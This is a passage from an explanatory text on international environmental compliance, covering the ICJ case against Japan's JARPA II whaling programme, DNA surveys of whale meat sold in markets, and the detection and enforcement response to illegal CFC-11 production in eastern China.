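Japan's first research programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 seasons. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005 and roughly doubled the yearly target for minkes, from 400 to 850, plus or minus 10 per cent. It also added yearly targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

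### The case for the hunt and the case against it

Japan had a serious argument. The Commission had justified the moratorium by saying that the data on whale stocks were too poor to manage whaling properly, and had promised to review it on the "best scientific advice", so a country that wanted the moratorium lifted had good reason to collect data. Japan said that some of the data, such as stomach contents and the ear plugs that show a whale's age, could only come from dead whales. It also said that selling the meat to pay for the work was common in fisheries research. Australia did not claim that the planned catches would harm the stocks.

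Critics pointed to Japanese statements made soon after the Commission adopted the moratorium. In 1983 a Japanese official said the government's aim was to ensure that whaling could continue "in some form or another", and the next year a government study group recommended scientific whaling as a way to continue in the Southern Ocean. Japan replied that its critics had taken these statements out of context. The critics also argued that researchers could learn more from skin samples, satellite tags and sighting surveys than from carcasses, and that a programme with no end date looked like a way to keep a fleet working until the ban was lifted.

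Australia sued Japan in May 2010, and New Zealand later intervened. Australia claimed that JARPA II was not for purposes of scientific research, and that Japan was therefore breaking three rules in the convention's schedule: the zero limits on commercial catches, a ban on using factory ships to hunt any large whale except minkes, and a ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary. It also accused Japan of breaking the rule on submitting proposals for review.

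### A test that did not depend on motive

The parties disagreed about how closely judges could examine a decision that the treaty gives to a government. Japan at first argued that the Court could ask only whether the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted the stricter standard that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The judges held that a government may decide whether to grant a permit and on what conditions, but that whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

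The court first asked whether the programme involved scientific research at all. It then asked whether the programme's use of lethal methods was reasonable, in design and implementation, given its stated objectives. Japan had to explain the objective basis for its decision.

The judges asked whether the research objectives alone justified the number of whales killed, not what officials privately wanted. A government often has several goals, they said, and a wish to preserve jobs or a whaling fleet would not by itself make a research programme illegal. But a government could not kill extra whales to raise money, even if it spent the money on science. Australia could therefore use Japan's published research plan and compare the planned killing with the reasons given for it. It did not need the sort of internal document that exposed the Soviet programmes.

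JARPA II easily passed the first part of the test, because its staff systematically collected and analysed data. The judges also accepted that some of the data required killing whales, but the outcome depended on how many were killed.

### How many whales does a study need?

One item in Japan's plan shows how much the number of whales to be killed depended on the researchers' choices. The researchers wanted to detect changes in the share of mature female minkes that were pregnant. The table shows how many whales Japan calculated they would have to kill each year to detect a steady fall from a starting rate of 90 per cent.

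| Length of study | Fall of 1 point a year | Fall of 1.5 points a year | Fall of 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1,617 | 663 | 348 |
| 12 years | 213 | 87 | 45 |

A slow change in the pregnancy rate is hard to distinguish from chance variation between samples. A longer study gives the rate more time to change and gives researchers more yearly figures to fit a trend line to. In the simplest case, the number of whales needed each year falls with the cube of the study's length, so doubling the length divides it by about eight. Japan's figures come close to this, falling by a factor of 7.6, from 663 whales a year for a six-year study to 87 for a twelve-year study. The six-year study would kill 3,978 whales in total, and the twelve-year study 1,044.

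The Japanese researchers chose six years and a fall of 1 to 1.5 points, which gave a range of 663 to 1,617 whales a year. They made similar choices for other items, such as blubber thickness and contaminant levels, and then picked a total of 850 that would suit most of the items.

Australia did not dispute the formula, and the Court did not find a six-year period unreasonable in itself, but Japan could not give a consistent reason for choosing it. Japan first said that researchers needed at least three readings from each area. At the hearings it said the period matched the programme's six-year review, then withdrew that explanation and said it matched the review period for the Commission's method of setting catch limits. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, called the choice "arbitrary". For most items the plan hardly explained why researchers needed to detect a particular rate of change, yet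 the choices consistently led to about 850 whales. The judges thought this supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards.

The targets for the larger whales were too low, which is as hard to defend scientifically as setting them too high. Japan said it needed more minkes because JARPA II would study how minkes, fins and humpbacks compete for food. But it used a twelve-year period for fins and humpbacks, so a review after six years could reveal little about competition. By the plan's own calculations, researchers needed at least 131 fins and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but the target was 50 of each.

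### Catches that did not follow the plan

The fleet killed 853 minke whales in the first season, then fell short of its target every year. It killed 505 and 551 in the next two seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. It killed ten fin whales in the first season and eight in the following six seasons combined, and never killed a humpback.

Japan blamed the shortfall in its catch on a fire aboard its factory ship and on sabotage by the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, an anti-whaling group whose members had rammed ships and thrown bottles of acid. The International Court of Justice thought sabotage could explain part of the shortfall, but catches had already dropped before the incidents Japan cited. The factory ship could not haul large fin whales aboard. Japan had suspended the humpback hunt at the request of the Commission's chair, a diplomatic rather than a scientific reason, though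 its permits still authorised the catch.

Japan caught fewer whales than it had planned, and Australia said it welcomed the lower numbers. But Japan left the programme's objectives and targets unchanged, while insisting that it could still produce useful results by running longer or accepting less accuracy. If so, it was hard to see why the programme had needed 850 whales a year.

Japan also could not show that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It produced a one-page summary of a disagreement from 1997 and an unpublished paper from 2007. The paper said lethal methods were "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat".

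The programme produced few scientific results. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither concerned the programme's objectives. Japan objected that nobody could fairly judge the output before the first formal review, due in 2014. The judges agreed that the main results could be expected only after the six- and twelve-year periods, but the first period had already ended. The number of papers is weaker evidence against the programme than the sample sizes, because honest research is often published slowly too.

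### The votes and the order

On 31 March 2014, the Court found by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken all three rules in the schedule. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more under that programme. It rejected Australia's procedural complaint by thirteen votes to three, because Japan had submitted its plan for review as the rules required.

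Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, dissented, and Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had appointed for the case, voted with the majority. Without these two, the vote against Japan would have been eleven to three. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), Owada thought the parties were divided because Australia and New Zealand read the convention in the light of changed attitudes to whales, while Japan read it as the treaty its drafters had made for managing a fishery.

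The majority did not choose between these readings. The International Court of Justice said that Article VIII called for neither a narrow nor a broad interpretation, and that it was not the court's role to settle disagreements about whaling policy. It rejected Australia's four-part definition of scientific research without offering its own. It declined to decide whether the earlier programme had contributed to science, and drew no conclusion about its legality. Japan's research whaling in the North Pacific was not part of the case.

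The court also never decided whether JARPA II was commercial whaling. It reasoned that the bans applied to all whaling that did not qualify as research or as subsistence hunting by indigenous people. Once Japan failed to justify the research exemption, nobody had to prove that Japan was whaling for profit.

Australia had also asked the court to forbid Japan from authorising any whaling that was not for scientific research. The judges thought this order unnecessary because the convention already forbade such whaling. They said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning before granting new permits. The ruling therefore ended one programme but left Japan able to design another.

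### From a new permit to no treaty

Japan said it would abide by the judgment, and it killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minkes a year for twelve years and no fins or humpbacks. An expert panel working for the Scientific Committee concluded in 2015 that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales, but Japan sent its fleet that December.

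Two months earlier, in October 2015, Japan had made another lawsuit much harder. The Court can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and Australia had relied on general declarations of acceptance by both countries. Japan now changed its declaration to exclude disputes about research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea. NEWREP-A's fixed duration and smaller target answered some of the criticisms, but no judge ever applied the 2014 test to it, and it is uncertain whether the programme would have passed.

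The fleet killed 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. That was well below the JARPA II target and below the program's average catch of about 450, but more than three times the 2012–13 catch. The judgment therefore looks more effective when measured against the target than against the fleet's recent catches.

Another treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), restricts trade in whale meat, including meat that a ship brings home from the high seas. In October 2018 its standing committee found that Japan was landing sei whales from its North Pacific research hunt for mainly commercial purposes, which the treaty forbids. The committee had examined the commercial use of the catch, a question the judges in The Hague had not needed to settle.

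In September 2018 the Whaling Commission rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal that would have opened the way to commercial whaling. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December and left the convention on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers began hunting commercially in Japan's territorial sea and its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. They stopped killing whales in the Antarctic. The government now sets its own quotas for minke, Bryde's and sei whales, and in 2024 it added fin whales.

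Japan is still bound by the law of the sea, which requires governments to work through "appropriate international organizations" to conserve whales. Japan argues that attending the Commission as an observer satisfies this requirement, but other governments doubt that it is enough. The moratorium does not apply to Japan's hunt unless Japan rejoins the Commission, as New Zealand did in 1976 after giving notice to leave in 1968. While it remains outside, Japan does not need Article VIII's research exemption to hunt whales.

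The judgment therefore ended one programme without closing the gap in the treaty. Any remaining member can still issue itself research permits, though others could now cite the judgment against it. Japan stayed in the convention for five years after losing, then left and continued part of the hunt outside it. The failed vote of 2018 was a more immediate cause of its departure than the judgment. Antarctic whaling also needed public money at a time when few Japanese people ate whale. Withdrawal did more for whales in the Antarctic than the judgment had, but it removed the only international limit that Japan had accepted on commercial catches in the waters around Japan.

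As the enforcement school would expect, there was a trade-off between how much the treaty required and whether Japan stayed in it. While Japan could use the research exception, the moratorium restricted it less than the text suggested. As the exception became harder to use, Japan had less reason to stay. Yet Japan also complied with the court's order as written, even though the court had no means of forcing it to, and then used lawful means to change the law that applied to it.

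### What was on sale in the shops

The judges could examine the declared hunt because Japan had documented it, but the documents could not show whether all the whale meat in Japanese shops came from that hunt. Scott Baker and Steve Palumbi, two biologists based in the United States, had begun to test this with DNA more than twenty years before the judgment.

They bought their first samples in Japan in 1993. BioWorld reported that the campaign group Earthtrust had asked them whether genetics could confirm its suspicions about illegal trade.

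Shops often labelled the meat just "whale". The two researchers did much of the laboratory work in their hotel rooms because of restrictions on carrying whale tissue across borders (Thanukos, 2010, *Evolutionary Trees from the Tabloids and Beyond*). They copied a stretch of DNA from each sample, sequenced it and compared the result with DNA from known species. *Molecular genetic identification of whale and dolphin products from commercial markets* (1996) reports that the first 16 products included minke, fin and humpback whales, as well as dolphins sold as whale.

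Minke meat could have come from the research programme, but the fin and humpback meat could not, because Japan was not then hunting either species. Thanukos notes that some of the meat might still have been legal if traders had stored it since before the restrictions, which would mean for between four and 27 years, depending on the species.

A species test is much less useful when meat from the same species is also sold legally. If there were no legal supply, any whale meat would be suspicious, but once research meat is in the shops, an illegal minke steak looks the same as a legal one and comes from the same species. Japan also allowed the sale of whales that died accidentally in fishing nets, known as *by-catch*, which gave sellers a second innocent explanation.

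Researchers can partly get around this by comparing populations within a species. Suppose 10 per cent of whales in the stock that research ships hunt carry a genetic variant, compared with 90 per cent in a protected stock. If 34 per cent of the meat on sale carries the variant, about 30 per cent of all the meat came from the protected stock, because 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34. Baker, Lento and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method in a study of 655 products bought in Japan and South Korea between 1993 and 1999, *Predicted decline of protected whales based on molecular genetic monitoring* (2000). They estimated that 31 per cent of the North Pacific minke products on the Japanese market came from a protected stock in the Sea of Japan, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 43 per cent.

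That is good evidence that the research catch did not account for all the minke meat. The researchers assumed the rest was unreported by-catch, but could not rule out illegal hunting or smuggling.

A fuller DNA profile can identify an individual whale. Baker, Steel and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, tested meat from sushi restaurants in Los Angeles and Seoul. The Los Angeles restaurant had sold sei whale. The 13 products from Seoul included four from Antarctic minkes, which do not live near Korea, and one from a fin whale whose profile matched meat bought in Japan in 2007. The probability of a chance match was about 7 in 100 billion. CITES forbids this trade, and American prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against the Los Angeles restaurant and its chef.

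The match shows that meat from one whale was sold in both countries. The researchers thought the whale likely came from the research hunt, but the match does not prove this, or that the Japanese government had any part in exporting the meat. Japan could have helped to settle the matter by sharing its register of DNA profiles of whales destined for sale, so that others could check the restaurant samples against it. A match would have confirmed that meat from a registered whale had been illegally exported, and finding none would have pointed to an unknown source of whales. But Japan had not agreed to share the register with an independent body, and researchers had to apply to the government for access to it. Japan also opposed using market surveys to monitor whaling.

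## Illegal CFC-11 in China: air measurements and undercover sampling

CFC-11 is easier to trace than whale meat, which researchers had to find in shops before they could test it. Most CFC-11 eventually leaks into the air, where instruments can detect it thousands of kilometres away. In 2018 scientists used such measurements to show that somebody was probably making the gas years after a worldwide ban. Others traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, and undercover campaigners found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. There is strong evidence that private firms in China broke the ban, but it is much less clear what officials knew or how far the publicity stopped the production.

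### The ban and the bodies that oversee it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of each listed chemical its members may produce and consume, and lowers the limits on a fixed timetable. Industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs by the end of 1995, and developing countries, including China, which joined in 1991, by 2010. The first replacements, HCFCs, damage the ozone layer less than CFCs, and members are now phasing them out too. The next replacements, HFCs, do the ozone layer almost no harm but warm the climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to cut HFCs as well.

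Every government reports its yearly production, imports and exports to the Ozone Secretariat, a small United Nations office. The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Chemicals that a factory turns into something else do not count towards the limits, so companies can still legally make carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The treaty also does not limit emissions of CFC-11, and gas made before the ban still leaks from old foam and refrigerators. Specialists call this stored gas the *bank*. Anyone who uses air measurements to look for illegal production therefore has to show that the gas did not come from the bank.

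Members may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Every country has now joined, so this rule has little effect today. Members also have to license imports and exports of the chemicals. Industrialised countries pay for the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries switch to other chemicals. China has received more from the fund than any other country, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024).

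The treaty also has a non-compliance procedure. A government can report itself or another government, and the Secretariat can also raise a case. A committee of ten members then seeks an agreed solution and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties. The meeting can offer aid, issue a caution, or suspend privileges such as trade or access to the Fund. In practice the committee works mainly from figures governments report. Those figures don't include secret factories, and a government can report zero production in good faith while one is running.

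### A decline that slowed down

Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions from its concentration at a few remote sites, because winds spread the gas almost evenly around the globe. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, explains that a year's emissions equal the change in the amount of gas in the air plus the amount that sunlight and chemical reactions destroy.

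CFC-11 lasts about 55 years in the air on average, so without emissions the amount there would fall by about 1.8 per cent a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by about 0.8 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing the other 1.0 per cent. From 2014 to 2018 it fell by only 0.5 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing 1.3 per cent. The atmosphere held roughly 5,400 gigagrams of the gas (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes), so the extra 0.3 per cent means emissions rose by about 16 gigagrams a year.

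This calculation is rough, partly because the total shrank during the period. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used a fuller model and found that annual emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams, from 54 in 2002–2012 to 67 in 2014–2016. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

A slower decline could also mean that the stratosphere was destroying less of the gas, or that air was moving differently between the stratosphere and the surface. Montzka and colleagues therefore looked for signs that would appear only if emissions had risen. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, so new emissions should widen the gap in concentration between the hemispheres, and the gap had widened by 50 per cent. Autumn winds also carry polluted air from eastern Asia to the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii.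 After 2012, CFC-11 concentrations there began to rise and fall with those of two other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts.

Simulations of the whole atmosphere reproduced the wider gap between the hemispheres only when emissions rose. But they also suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase, which was the most serious objection to the original estimate. A later analysis, which Chipperfield and colleagues adopted, corrected for circulation and put the increase at 13 ± 7 gigagrams, the same central estimate as before with a wider margin of error.

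The remaining possible source was the bank, the CFC-11 still held in old foam and equipment. Demolishing old buildings releases the gas, but the United States, which has many such buildings, was emitting less of it in 2014 than in 2008. If the reported production figures were true, the rate of leakage from the bank would have had to double within fifteen years. The researchers thought this improbable and concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

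### From two islands to two provinces

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country the gas came from. For a May 2019 paper in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used two closer stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, a Dialogue Earth article by members of the team, reports that readings at both stations jumped when polluted air from nearby industrial regions passed over, and that these spikes had grown since 2013.

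To find where a spike came from, scientists run a weather model backwards. They release thousands of imaginary particles at the station and follow them upwind for several days to see which areas the air crossed near the ground. This shows how much a given emission in each area would have raised the reading.

Suppose there are only two provinces, A and B. On Monday, each gigagram a year that A emits adds 2 units to the reading, and each gigagram from B adds 1. On Tuesday the wind has shifted, so each gigagram from A adds 1 unit and each from B adds 3. If the station records 8 units above the background level on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, then 2A + B = 8 and A + 3B = 9. The only solution is that A emits 3 gigagrams a year and B emits 2. Real studies divide the map into many more areas and use years of readings, with statistical methods that allow for errors in the weather data and instruments.

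The method cannot identify individual factories. If two plants in province A are a few kilometres apart, the same winds cross both almost every day. A gigagram from either plant raises the readings by the same amount, so the equations determine only their combined emissions, and more readings from the same stations hardly help. In practice, the method can distinguish areas tens to hundreds of kilometres across, and only within about 1,000 kilometres of a station.

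Rigby and colleagues ran four such models and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7 gigagrams a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. All four models placed the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei provinces. The table gives later estimates, in gigagrams a year, from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) by NOAA, the American government agency where Montzka works.

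| Period | Whole world | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The Protocol's scientific panel attributed 60 ± 40 per cent of the rise to eastern China, so the region may have caused anywhere from a fifth of the increase to nearly all of it. Nobody has located the remaining sources, because too few stations operate in the rest of Asia, Africa and South America. The team wrote that it would not have solved the puzzle if the Chinese sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

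The 2019 study also could not determine which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. CFC-11 can escape from the plant that makes it, the workshop that blows it into foam, or the finished foam. The gas in the air is the same whatever its source, so someone had to ask people to find out who was using it.

### Undercover in the foam trade

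Within weeks of the 2018 study, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, began contacting 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading sites. Twenty-one companies in ten provinces and cities replied, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Staff told EIA that CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. In a second report in November 2018, EIA published tests of foam samples from three Chinese companies, and all the samples contained CFC-11.

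EIA also had a theory about why firms had gone back to a banned gas. Foam makers had replaced CFC-11 with an HCFC, which China began phasing out in 2013. At about the same time, stricter fire and energy standards for buildings changed the demand for foam. The price of the HCFC rose, and small firms could save money by secretly buying CFC-11 mixed into the liquid ingredients for foam. This explanation fits when emissions began to rise, but it would also fit a rise in any other country that restricted HCFCs at the time.

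The admissions are good evidence that the practice was common among firms selling foam chemicals online. One salesman might invent a cheap ingredient to win an order, but 18 firms are unlikely to have all falsely admitted to the same crime, and laboratory tests support the admissions. EIA's national estimate of about 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes of emissions a year is less reliable because EIA had to extrapolate from a small group of firms that were willing to talk. EIA also already knew the published range for the global increase, 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

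### What China disputed

EIA gave the Chinese government the names of ten firms in June 2018 and nine more on 6 July. Five days later the Protocol's members met in Vienna, where EIA handed out its report. On the last day, China's delegation asked the other governments to condemn it, saying that EIA had used illegal methods and unreliable sources, including social media. Inspectors had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine of the nineteen firms. They were waiting for test results from one and still investigating the other nine.

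The delegation was more respectful towards the scientists, although it suggested that they should have warned the governments concerned before publishing. A warning would have let inspectors act sooner, but it would also have given any official protecting a factory time to alert the owner.

After the 2019 study, a spokesman for the Ministry of Ecology and Environment said that investigations had not found large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam. Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that the estimate rested on too few stations and could be wrong by nearly 50 per cent. Rigby replied that the team had already published a margin of about 3,000 tonnes either way, and that a smaller increase would hardly explain the readings. Yao was right that there were few stations, but this makes the estimate less precise in both directions and is no reason to think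 that the true figure was close to zero.

Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, had a better argument when he asked, "Who uses so much illegal CFC-11?" Foam releases its gas slowly, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean that firms were using tens of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11. Caixin put the figure at 70,000 tonnes, assuming that a tenth of the gas escapes. China's entire production quota for the legal HCFC was just over 60,000 tonnes.

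The answer depends on how much gas escapes during foam-making. The Protocol's technical panel estimated that production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year would explain the global emissions increase of 13,000 tonnes, which is roughly three to five tonnes produced for each extra tonne emitted. At that ratio, eastern China's increase of 7,000 tonnes would require about 22,000 to 38,000 tonnes of production a year. That is still a very large illegal trade, but China had about 40 per cent of the world market for polyurethane foam and could plausibly have absorbed it.

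Yao later co-wrote the scientific panel's 2021 report, and Hu served on its advisory group. The report attributes a large part of the global increase to eastern China, and the region's increase to new production.

### Inspections, rewards and new tests

The government searched for CFC-11 while it disputed the numbers. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies across the country. The Government of China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) says that they tested products from 394 companies with portable detectors, and fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan after laboratory tests confirmed illegal use. The average fine was about 230,000 yuan (roughly US$34,000). Yang and Caixin put the number of companies whose products contained CFC-11 at ten.

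Ten out of 394 is 2.5 per cent, while 86 per cent of the firms that answered EIA admitted using the gas. The two groups were not comparable, since EIA had approached firms that advertised online and the ministry covered the whole country. By August, foam makers had also read the news and had time to clean out their tanks. But workers at one factory in Hebei told EIA that when they were tipped off about visits by central inspectors, they piled up the materials and hid them. EIA could learn more because it posed no threat to the people it questioned.

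A second round of inspections, in the summer of 2019, covered 656 firms in eleven provinces and municipalities. Officials tested products from 322 of them and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for retesting. Even if only some of those samples were confirmed positive, foam makers may still have been using CFC-11 a year after the scandal, possibly from old stock.

At first, the ministry had no standard method for finding CFC-11 in the blended liquids that foam makers buy, so it developed two, one for laboratories and one for portable detectors. By September 2019 it had sent out 30 detectors and built six regional testing laboratories. Ten producers of HCFC-22, a refrigerant, set up a hotline that offered informers between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and the largest reward was more than twice the average fine.

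Officials also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 companies in China produced it as a by-product, far fewer than made foam. From June 2019 the ministry sent teams to all 16 in consecutive two-week shifts and ordered companies to install meters that record their output continuously.

Changing the law took longer. The ministry planned to finish revising its main regulation on ozone-depleting substances in 2020, but the new version, with much higher penalties, took effect only in March 2024. The existing rules punished companies that produced without a quota permit, but it was unclear whether this offence covered chemicals that China had phased out, since nobody could get a permit for them. In September 2019 the ministry issued a legal opinion confirming that it did.

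### Thirty tonnes found, thousands missing

In July 2018 the authorities demolished two illegal CFC-11 plants. One was behind a seafood workshop in Dandong, in Liaoning province. It had two sets of production equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, but no CFC-11 and no production records. The other was in an idle building at a machining company in Mengzhou, in Henan province, where China reported finding 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11. In May 2019 inspectors found a third plant, also in Henan, with 13 tonnes of CFC-11.

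The air measurements implied that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 extra tonnes a year, so the 29.9 tonnes inspectors found equals about a day and a half of those emissions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because inspectors count only the stock on site when they arrive, and a plant that sells its product every week never has much in stock.

An earlier case shows that seizures can greatly understate production. In 2015 inspectors in Shandong found that one company had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012. Yet China Daily reports that from 2010 to mid-2018 the authorities seized and destroyed 84 tonnes in all 14 cases involving the gas. If other illegal plants were as productive as the one in Shandong, between 20 and 34 of them could have supplied the 22,000 to 38,000 tonnes that eastern China's emissions seem to require. The authorities therefore seem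 to have missed most of the production, though they could have done so without missing hundreds of factories.

In 2021 EIA pointed out that China's enforcement data still did not match EIA's findings or the scale of the emissions. By then the emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year, but the ministry had described the destruction of only three plants since the scandal began. The other producers may have closed quietly when the risk rose, or local authorities may have shut them down without publicizing it. In either case, nobody outside China knows who they were, how much CFC-11 they made or who bought it.

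### Tolerated, or beyond the state's reach?

No known evidence suggests that the Chinese government ordered the production or profited from it. The remaining explanations are that officials could not stop it or that they tolerated it, and the explanation may differ between levels of government.

Yang emphasises that China lacked the capacity to enforce the ban. It had concentrated the legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals in about 50 companies, which inspectors visited often. The foam trade was made up of many small firms, and inspecting them all as often would have cost far more than seemed worthwhile. Regulators did not expect anyone to return to CFC-11, so they had no procedure or equipment for finding it. China told the other parties in November 2018 that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

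But the government could have built this testing capacity earlier. The ministry equipped most provinces with detectors and built six laboratories within about a year of deciding it needed them, and China had a large chemical industry and access to the Multilateral Fund. The government's failure to make the effort sooner is hard to excuse under a duty of due diligence.

Officials also had warning of the problem, because they had been finding illegal CFC-11 plants since 2010, including the large one in Shandong, where the air measurements later showed one of the largest increases. In 2017, the year before the *Nature* study, Shao Changying, the head of compliance at Shandong's environmental protection office, published an article in the journal *Polyurethane Industry*. Shao wrote that many companies in the province had illegally bought or used CFC-11, and blamed cheap production and the low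 risk of punishment. An official covering up for the industry would hardly have published this, so Shao's office may have wanted to act but lacked the power.

According to the technical panel, producing enough CFC-11 to explain the global rise in emissions would have required 45 to 120 gigagrams a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. Companies worldwide made about 203 gigagrams for permitted uses in 2014. Unless the illegal producers had a hidden source, somebody was diverting a large amount from legal plants, and an audit of those plants might have revealed it years before any air sample did.

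The evidence of local collusion is thin by comparison. The tips that the Hebei workers described could have come from officials or from a neighbouring factory that inspectors had just visited. A salesman also has reason to assure a customer that the police are no problem. Most likely, some provincial and local authorities tolerated violations they knew about, and the ministry in Beijing had enough warning to look harder but did not. No public evidence shows that national leaders understood the scale of the problem before May 2018.

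### Did exposure end it?

The study appeared in May 2018, inspections began that summer, and global emissions were 18 ± 6 gigagrams lower in 2019 than in 2018. This timing suggests that the inspections worked, but it is not conclusive, because emissions lag behind production. Foam makers use up their stocks, and new foam goes on leaking. Scientists therefore also measured two gases that escape when CFC-11 is made.

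CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, and the same reaction usually produces another banned gas, CFC-12. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose after 2012 and fell back in about 2017. Its CFC-12 emissions dropped sharply after 2016 and were too small to distinguish from zero in 2017–2019. Both declines began before the *Nature* study came out, which suggests that producers were already cutting back.

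CFC-12 is an imperfect sign of production, since a careful producer can make CFC-11 while producing very little CFC-12, and the estimates for a single region are uncertain. But the two gases changed at about the same time. Central government teams had begun touring the provinces in 2016 to inspect all kinds of polluters, and they may have frightened the operators of illegal chemical plants as well as legal ones. Montzka had also discussed the odd CFC-11 readings at American scientific meetings that year, but only as a puzzle that air circulation might explain.

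Exposure therefore probably did not start the decline, but it may well have completed it. Eastern China's emissions in 2018 were below their peak but still above their 2019 level, and inspectors found a working site with 13 tonnes of product as late as May 2019. An industry source told Caixin in June 2019 that the crackdown had raised the price of CFC-11 only briefly. Without the study, the ministry would have had little reason to design tests for a gas it believed was gone, and producers who had stopped during a general clean-up could have started again once the clean-up ended.

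About 40 per cent of the global fall in emissions happened outside eastern China, again in places nobody has identified. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* raised the possibility that Chinese companies had exported the gas in foam or in premixed ingredients. If they had, closing plants in China would also have reduced emissions in the countries that bought from them. Producers elsewhere may equally have stopped for their own reasons.

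The damage to the ozone layer was small because the surge was short. The scientific panel estimated that the surge would delay global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years and the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 0.5 to 3.1 years. Part of the CFC-11 is still inside buildings. By 2019 the amount stored in eastern China was about 75 gigagrams larger than before 2013, so the region will keep emitting illegally made gas for decades, and scientists will have to allow for these emissions when they interpret future air measurements.

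### No finding and no penalty

The parties never formally found that China had broken the Protocol, and they imposed no penalty. In November 2018 they asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate and urged all members to make sure the phase-out of CFC-11 lasted. Yang argues that China avoided a formal finding by acting quickly, reporting often and holding public events. It even invited EIA to discuss enforcement, a few months after asking others to condemn EIA's report.

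China still risked losing money from the Multilateral Fund. In July 2018 Japan told the other parties that it might be hard to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if countries that received its money were still producing CFC-11. The Fund's executive committee then reviewed China's monitoring and enforcement in detail, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A government that expects more grants has reason to satisfy that committee, whatever happens under the non-compliance procedure. Beijing also gave up little by stopping the production, because the profits belonged to small private firms. By contrast, the Soviet leaders who received complaints about Biopreparat would have had to give up a weapons programme of their own.

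Without a formal finding, nobody had to establish which officials had known what, so there is no official account of how the best-measured violation in the treaty's history happened. The other governments may have thought this was a reasonable concession in return for cooperation.

### HFC-23 and the Kigali meeting of 2026

Scientists have since found a similar mismatch for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. FECO, the Chinese environment ministry's office for international cooperation, says China has banned factories from venting it directly since 15 September 2021.

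The amount in the air nevertheless implies much higher emissions than governments report. The Protocol's scientific panel estimated the gap for 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, slightly more than the year before and close in weight to the whole CFC-11 surge. IGSD (2024), an environmental law institute, notes that the panel's September 2024 report highlighted emissions from China. When the parties discussed the matter that autumn, the United States proposed a decision, China responded with its own draft, and the parties then agreed on a text.

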